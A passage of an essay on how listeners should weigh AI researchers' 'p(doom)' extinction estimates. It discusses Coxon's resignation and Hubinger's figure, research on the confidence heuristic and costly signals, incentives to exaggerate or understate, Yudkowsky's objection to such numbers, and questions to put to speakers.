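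Only Hubinger gave a number. Coxon said "could," which is compatible with a probability of 1 percent or 90 percent. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, then about four years away, while Hubinger's was ten years away. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, combines the two statements and reports a greater than 10 percent chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which neither man had said.

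### Models, appeals, colleagues and fear

Coxon has explained at least part of the reasoning behind his warning. In November he said that a chart from Anthropic's presentation to investors was an important factor in his decision to leave, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026). The chart tracks how much less computing power the company needs to train a model because its methods have improved. A multiplier of 4 means the company could train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. Steady exponential growth would be a straight line on the chart's logarithmic axis, and Coxon thinks the curve rises faster than that. He expects AI to take over the research into better methods soon, compress decades of progress into months, and, by the end of 2027, produce dangerous systems that nobody understands.

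The chart's axis has no numbers, and a footnote says the points' positions are approximate and illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thinks this footnote leaves the chart with no content, while a former Anthropic employee calls the footnote standard legal language. Even if Coxon reads the curve correctly, it is evidence only about the speed of progress. He accepts that it doesn't strictly imply an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, and it has no bearing on whether the resulting systems would kill anyone. His model is therefore most detailed about the speed of progress, which sceptics dispute less than the rest of the argument.

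His thread also openly called for action. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him urging researchers at the labs to call for different conditions instead of putting their heads down, and suggesting a temporary ban on improving AI models. This appeal hardly helps a listener decide whether he means what he says. Somebody who wants these changes has a reason to choose frightening words, but a person who sincerely expected a catastrophe would make the same appeal.

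Some evidence suggests that people's colleagues influence their estimates. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon told Wired that he heard the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time" inside Anthropic, and that the consensus there was that the next year or two would be crunch time for humanity. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people had not deeply taken in the stakes. If he is right about both companies, much of the difference in fear probably comes from who joins each one and what colleagues tell one another, since the two build similar systems. Concern about safety was one reason Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, so self-selection is likely. This is one man's impression, and he worked at Anthropic for only four months. Still, if a whole office shares an estimate, that is weaker evidence than the same number of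 people reaching it independently.

Fear can raise estimates too. In a 1983 study by the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, students read a news story about one person's death and then estimated how many people die from various causes. They gave higher figures than students who hadn't read such a story, even for causes unrelated to the story. A fearful mood could help explain why participants in the 2022 tournament who feared AI also tended to fear engineered diseases and nuclear war, but a considered view that the world is fragile could also help explain it.

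An AFP reporter who met Coxon in November wrote that the publicity had taken a toll on him and that he occasionally stared into space. According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he said he felt fine and was more scared about the state of the world than troubled in his own life. A stranger can't diagnose him from this. His belief and the attention it brought could easily have caused any distress, so it would be unfair to dismiss the belief as a product of that distress.

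### Whether listeners take confidence for knowledge

A person who wanted to impress would have good reason to give a number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction. Shendruk calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign", backed by the speaker's reputation instead of data. Neither has measured how listeners react, but psychologists have studied such reactions to other kinds of advice.

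In "Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers" (2004), Paul Price and Eric Stone showed people two imaginary financial advisers' probabilities that various stocks would rise, along with what the stocks had done. One adviser's probabilities were moderate and well calibrated, while the other's were more extreme and therefore overconfident. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought this adviser knew more and had been right more often about which way the stocks would move, though both had been right equally often. Price and Stone call this tendency to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge a confidence heuristic. It can lead people to rely on less accurate forecasts, because the overconfident adviser's probabilities have a worse Brier score.

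Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found a limit to this effect in "Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?" (2018). In eleven studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, such as a sports match, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not rate advisers lower for giving a probability, giving a range, or saying that one result was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they chose the one who gave uncertain advice more often than the one who gave certain advice.

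The two results are consistent if listeners reward a confident manner but don't insist on certainty. Hubinger probably gained credibility by giving a figure at all, but he could have said "somewhere between 10 and 40 percent" without losing much of it, as long as he said it firmly. The public will probably listen to a speaker who gives a range instead of one exact number.

The confidence heuristic gives sceptics as much undeserved credit as it gives pessimists, because an adviser who says 1 percent is as extreme as one who says 99.

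Listeners can usually punish false confidence. In a 2007 study of mock trials by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, a witness who had been sure of a detail that turned out to be wrong lost more credibility than one who had been unsure of it. With extinction, nobody will be able to point out the error in time, so a speaker can benefit for decades from sounding certain.

### What a costly act proves

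Anyone can say "80 percent" without giving anything up. The estimate is more credible when the speaker also does something that people who didn't believe it would be unlikely to do. Let b be what the speaker gains from being believed, such as fame or influence, and let c be what they lose by acting. Someone who doesn't fear AI will act only if b is greater than c. Someone who does fear it has another reason to act, worth v to them, because they want to stop contributing to the danger or hope to reduce it. They will act if b + v is greater than c. When c is between b and b + v, only the speaker who fears AI will act, so the act distinguishes the two.

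Coxon's resignation seems to meet this condition. *Scoop*, an Axios interview (Mills, 2026), reports that he left after four months, while employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in its initial public offering in November. Most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). He did become famous, but he could hardly have expected 100 million readers.

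However, Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University on November 9, a professor asked whether this undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" and said, "I like money, bro", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. After a few days of ridicule, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

His answer was embarrassing but is weak evidence of insincerity. Someone who thinks there is a substantial chance of extinction still has a use for money if it doesn't happen. The slowdown he asked for would also probably have lowered the value of his shares, so he was arguing against his own financial interest while he held them. His promise is weaker evidence of sincerity than his resignation, because he made it under public pressure and hasn't named the recipients.

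Hubinger's decision to stay at Anthropic tells a listener almost nothing about whether he believes his own number. Believing it would be a reason to leave only if leaving would reduce the risk. If he thinks his work there makes extinction even slightly less likely, his belief is a reason to stay. Someone who secretly thought the risk was zero might also stay, for the salary. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, plausibly treats Hubinger's decision to stay and Coxon's decision to leave as different conclusions from the same reasoning. Coxon said at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he could imagine going back.

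Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is better evidence that he means what he says, because he leads the research that is supposed to produce one and he wrote this seven weeks before Anthropic published its IPO filing. But he may have risked less than an employee elsewhere would have, since the head of Anthropic has given a 25 percent chance that things go really badly.

None of this shows that either man is right. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transport worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning that the world would face judgement on May 21. He was clearly sincere, but he was wrong. Coxon has far better evidence than Fitzpatrick had because he has worked on AI models. Giving up his shares did not add to that evidence.

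Sofia, the listener from the previous section, can work out roughly how much proof of sincerity should change her estimate. She thought that 30 in 100 informed people would say 80 percent or more if the case for doom is strong, and 10 in 100 if it is weak. Suppose four of the 30 and four of the 10 are exaggerating. If she knows that a randomly chosen speaker is sincere, she can leave those people out, and the likelihood ratio rises from 30/10 to 26/6, or about 4.3. Her credence that the case is strong becomes 32.5 percent instead of 25, and her p(doom) becomes 27 percent instead of 22. The change is small because six sincere people in 100 would still say 80 percent or more if the case were weak, and a sacrifice doesn't rule out an honest mistake.

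### Whether talk of doom sells AI

Many critics regard numbers like Hubinger's as promotion for the AI industry. Fortune notes that sceptics see warnings from AI companies as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Cynics mentioned in the L.A. Times think the biggest companies want to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. Shendruk adds that people worried about extinction may pay less attention to the harm AI is doing now, and to who profits from it.

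The first of these theories is partly right. The chart that alarmed Coxon was part of a sales presentation. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown told investors that gains in training efficiency could come even faster as the company approaches recursive self-improvement, which is what Coxon and Hubinger fear. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company also presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. So a belief that AI will soon be enormously powerful does help sell shares. It is much less clear that a belief in extinction does, since extinction would make the shares worthless.

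Anthropic's IPO filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and 93 of its 335 pages describe risks of all kinds. SpaceX's filing has 38 pages on risks, out of more than 250. These disclosures are weak evidence of either boasting or brave honesty. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on IPOs, who says companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. They have a legal reason to do so, because shareholders can sue over a danger that a company hid.

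The warnings also carry risks that advertising normally doesn't. Anthropic tells investors that its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules and worse treatment in government purchasing, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the fears of people who build AI and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Such a ban would hurt the leading companies most, so it doesn't fit the theory that they want to keep out competitors, though milder rules might fit it better.

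Anthropic's wider behaviour gives evidence both for and against the theory that its warnings are promotion. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin listed acts that seem to contradict the warnings, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and the end of the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe. Amodei replied with a list of acts against the company's commercial interests, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China, and remarked that somebody could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them. The main weakness of the promotion theory is that if such acts also count as clever marketing, no behaviour could count against it.

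The theory that people give high estimates to promote AI companies is weakest when applied to individuals. Coxon had no Anthropic shares left to promote, as he pointed out to Mills, and he was asking for a halt to the work that makes such shares valuable. In AI Impacts' latest survey, about half of the researchers gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10 percent chance, and employees of the leading companies were probably underrepresented among them. Suspicion is reasonable when a company describes how powerful its next product will be, but that doesn't justify dismissing every high p(doom) as marketing.

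### Pressure to exaggerate and to understate

A speaker may also adjust a sincere estimate to allow for how much listeners will discount it. Suppose Olga believes the probability is 20 percent, and she is talking to an official who starts at 2 percent and gives her estimate a quarter of the weight. If she says 20, the official moves to 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 2, or 6.5 percent. To bring the official to 20 percent, she would have to say 74.

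If the official suspects this and cuts the weight to a tenth, a claim of 74 percent raises the official's estimate to only about 9 percent. The cut also reduces the influence of honest speakers, so someone who truthfully says 20 percent now moves the official from 2 percent to just 3.8. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when a speaker and a listener want somewhat different things, statements that carry no penalty can convey only coarse information. In that situation, a listener might reasonably conclude that Karim's 80 percent means "high" but learn nothing from his saying 80 rather than 60.

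There is little direct evidence that people inflate their p(doom) like this, though few would admit it. There is more evidence of pressure to understate it. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear to him in private. His account is hearsay, but Hinton has openly said that he doesn't give his own figure, which is over 50 percent, because others think the risk is lower. People also tend to stop listening to anyone whose number seems absurd to them, which encourages speakers to give numbers their audience will tolerate. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" could mean 11 percent, or it could be a polite understatement of 50 percent.

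An employee speaking for a company is probably under more pressure to sound calm, and a campaigner to sound alarmed. A listener could correct for this by raising the employee's number and lowering the campaigner's, but nobody knows by how much. It is safer to ask the speaker for something harder to slant than a single percentage.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky has long distrusted p(doom) figures and would rather people didn't ask for them. In a 2008 essay he advised against using non-numerical methods to produce what look like numerical probabilities, because "numbers should come from numbers". He also thinks that forcing an intuition into a probability may distort a person's thinking. He prefers the question of which minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

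People who sympathise with him add that a number doesn't show how someone arrived at it. Two people who have each averaged a list of figures and both say "seven" will assume they agree, though their lists may have nothing in common. Before they spoke, they knew that they didn't know each other's views, and now they may not realise it.

His question shows differences that a percentage doesn't. Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but Coxon has since said that Anthropic should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement and that only political action will slow the companies down. In his post, Hubinger said that the company was trying its best, and he proposed no policy. We would probably learn more from asking both men what would be sufficient than from getting a second percentage.

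Critics reply that answering the question requires more certainty than anyone has. One compares it to asking somebody in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. There might be no single necessary policy, and several policies that are insufficient alone could be enough together. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that when we ask what would fix a door, we want to hear about the broken hinge, not the probability that a new one will work. This analogy fairly describes what Yudkowsky wants, but the future of AI is much harder to understand than a door.

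Others argue that people who work to prevent a takeover need probabilities to choose between projects. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a careful company will have a long lead and a 70 percent chance of a close race. She puts the risk of takeover at 20 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second. One project would cut the first risk to 15 percent, and another would cut the second to 57 percent.

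- The first project reduces the overall risk by 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 percentage points.
- The second reduces it by 0.7 × 3, or 2.1 points, so it is the better choice even though its effect looks smaller.

The researcher needed probabilities to make this comparison, but didn't use the overall risk, which is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 60, or 48 percent. The critics are right that probabilities of takeover can guide decisions, and Yudkowsky seems right that the overall risk, which people usually ask for, is the least useful of them.

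### A bare 95 percent and "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Shendruk's table of p(doom) figures lists Yudkowsky at more than 95 percent and identifies him as the author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional claim and p(doom) is not, so someone could be 99 percent sure that the title is true and still have a p(doom) of about 10 percent if they expected governments to agree on a ban and enforce it.

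The title also answers Yudkowsky's own question about policy. If it is true, it is enough that nobody builds superintelligence, but not that the most responsible company builds it first. By Coxon's account, people at Anthropic believe they must build it themselves despite the risk, because nobody else will act responsibly. The word "anyone" contradicts this plan. An estimate of 95 percent alone doesn't, because someone could give it while believing that a careful builder would succeed but that a careless one will almost certainly get there first.

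The title is also easier to argue with. A critic could describe a builder who would succeed, or a way for some people to survive. The book's claim is narrower than its title, since it is about superintelligence built with techniques and understanding like today's. The title doesn't show how sure its authors are, so a listener who wants to compare it with other people's views still needs a probability for the conditional claim.

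### Questions to ask

A listener who hears only "my p(doom) is 80 percent" can learn much more by asking the speaker a few short questions:

- What exactly do you think will happen, by when, and what are you assuming that people do about it? Hubinger's post answers the first two parts, but not the third.
- What would you have said before you heard anyone else's number? Somebody who can't remember may be repeating the opinion of their friends.
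- Which step in your reasoning are you least sure of, and what could you see in the next two years that would halve your estimate? A person with a worked-out model should find this fairly easy. Someone who is mainly expressing fear or loyalty probably won't.
- Which policy would reduce the risk most, and what would your number be if governments adopted it?
- What have you done differently because you believe this, and what do you stand to gain if I believe it too?
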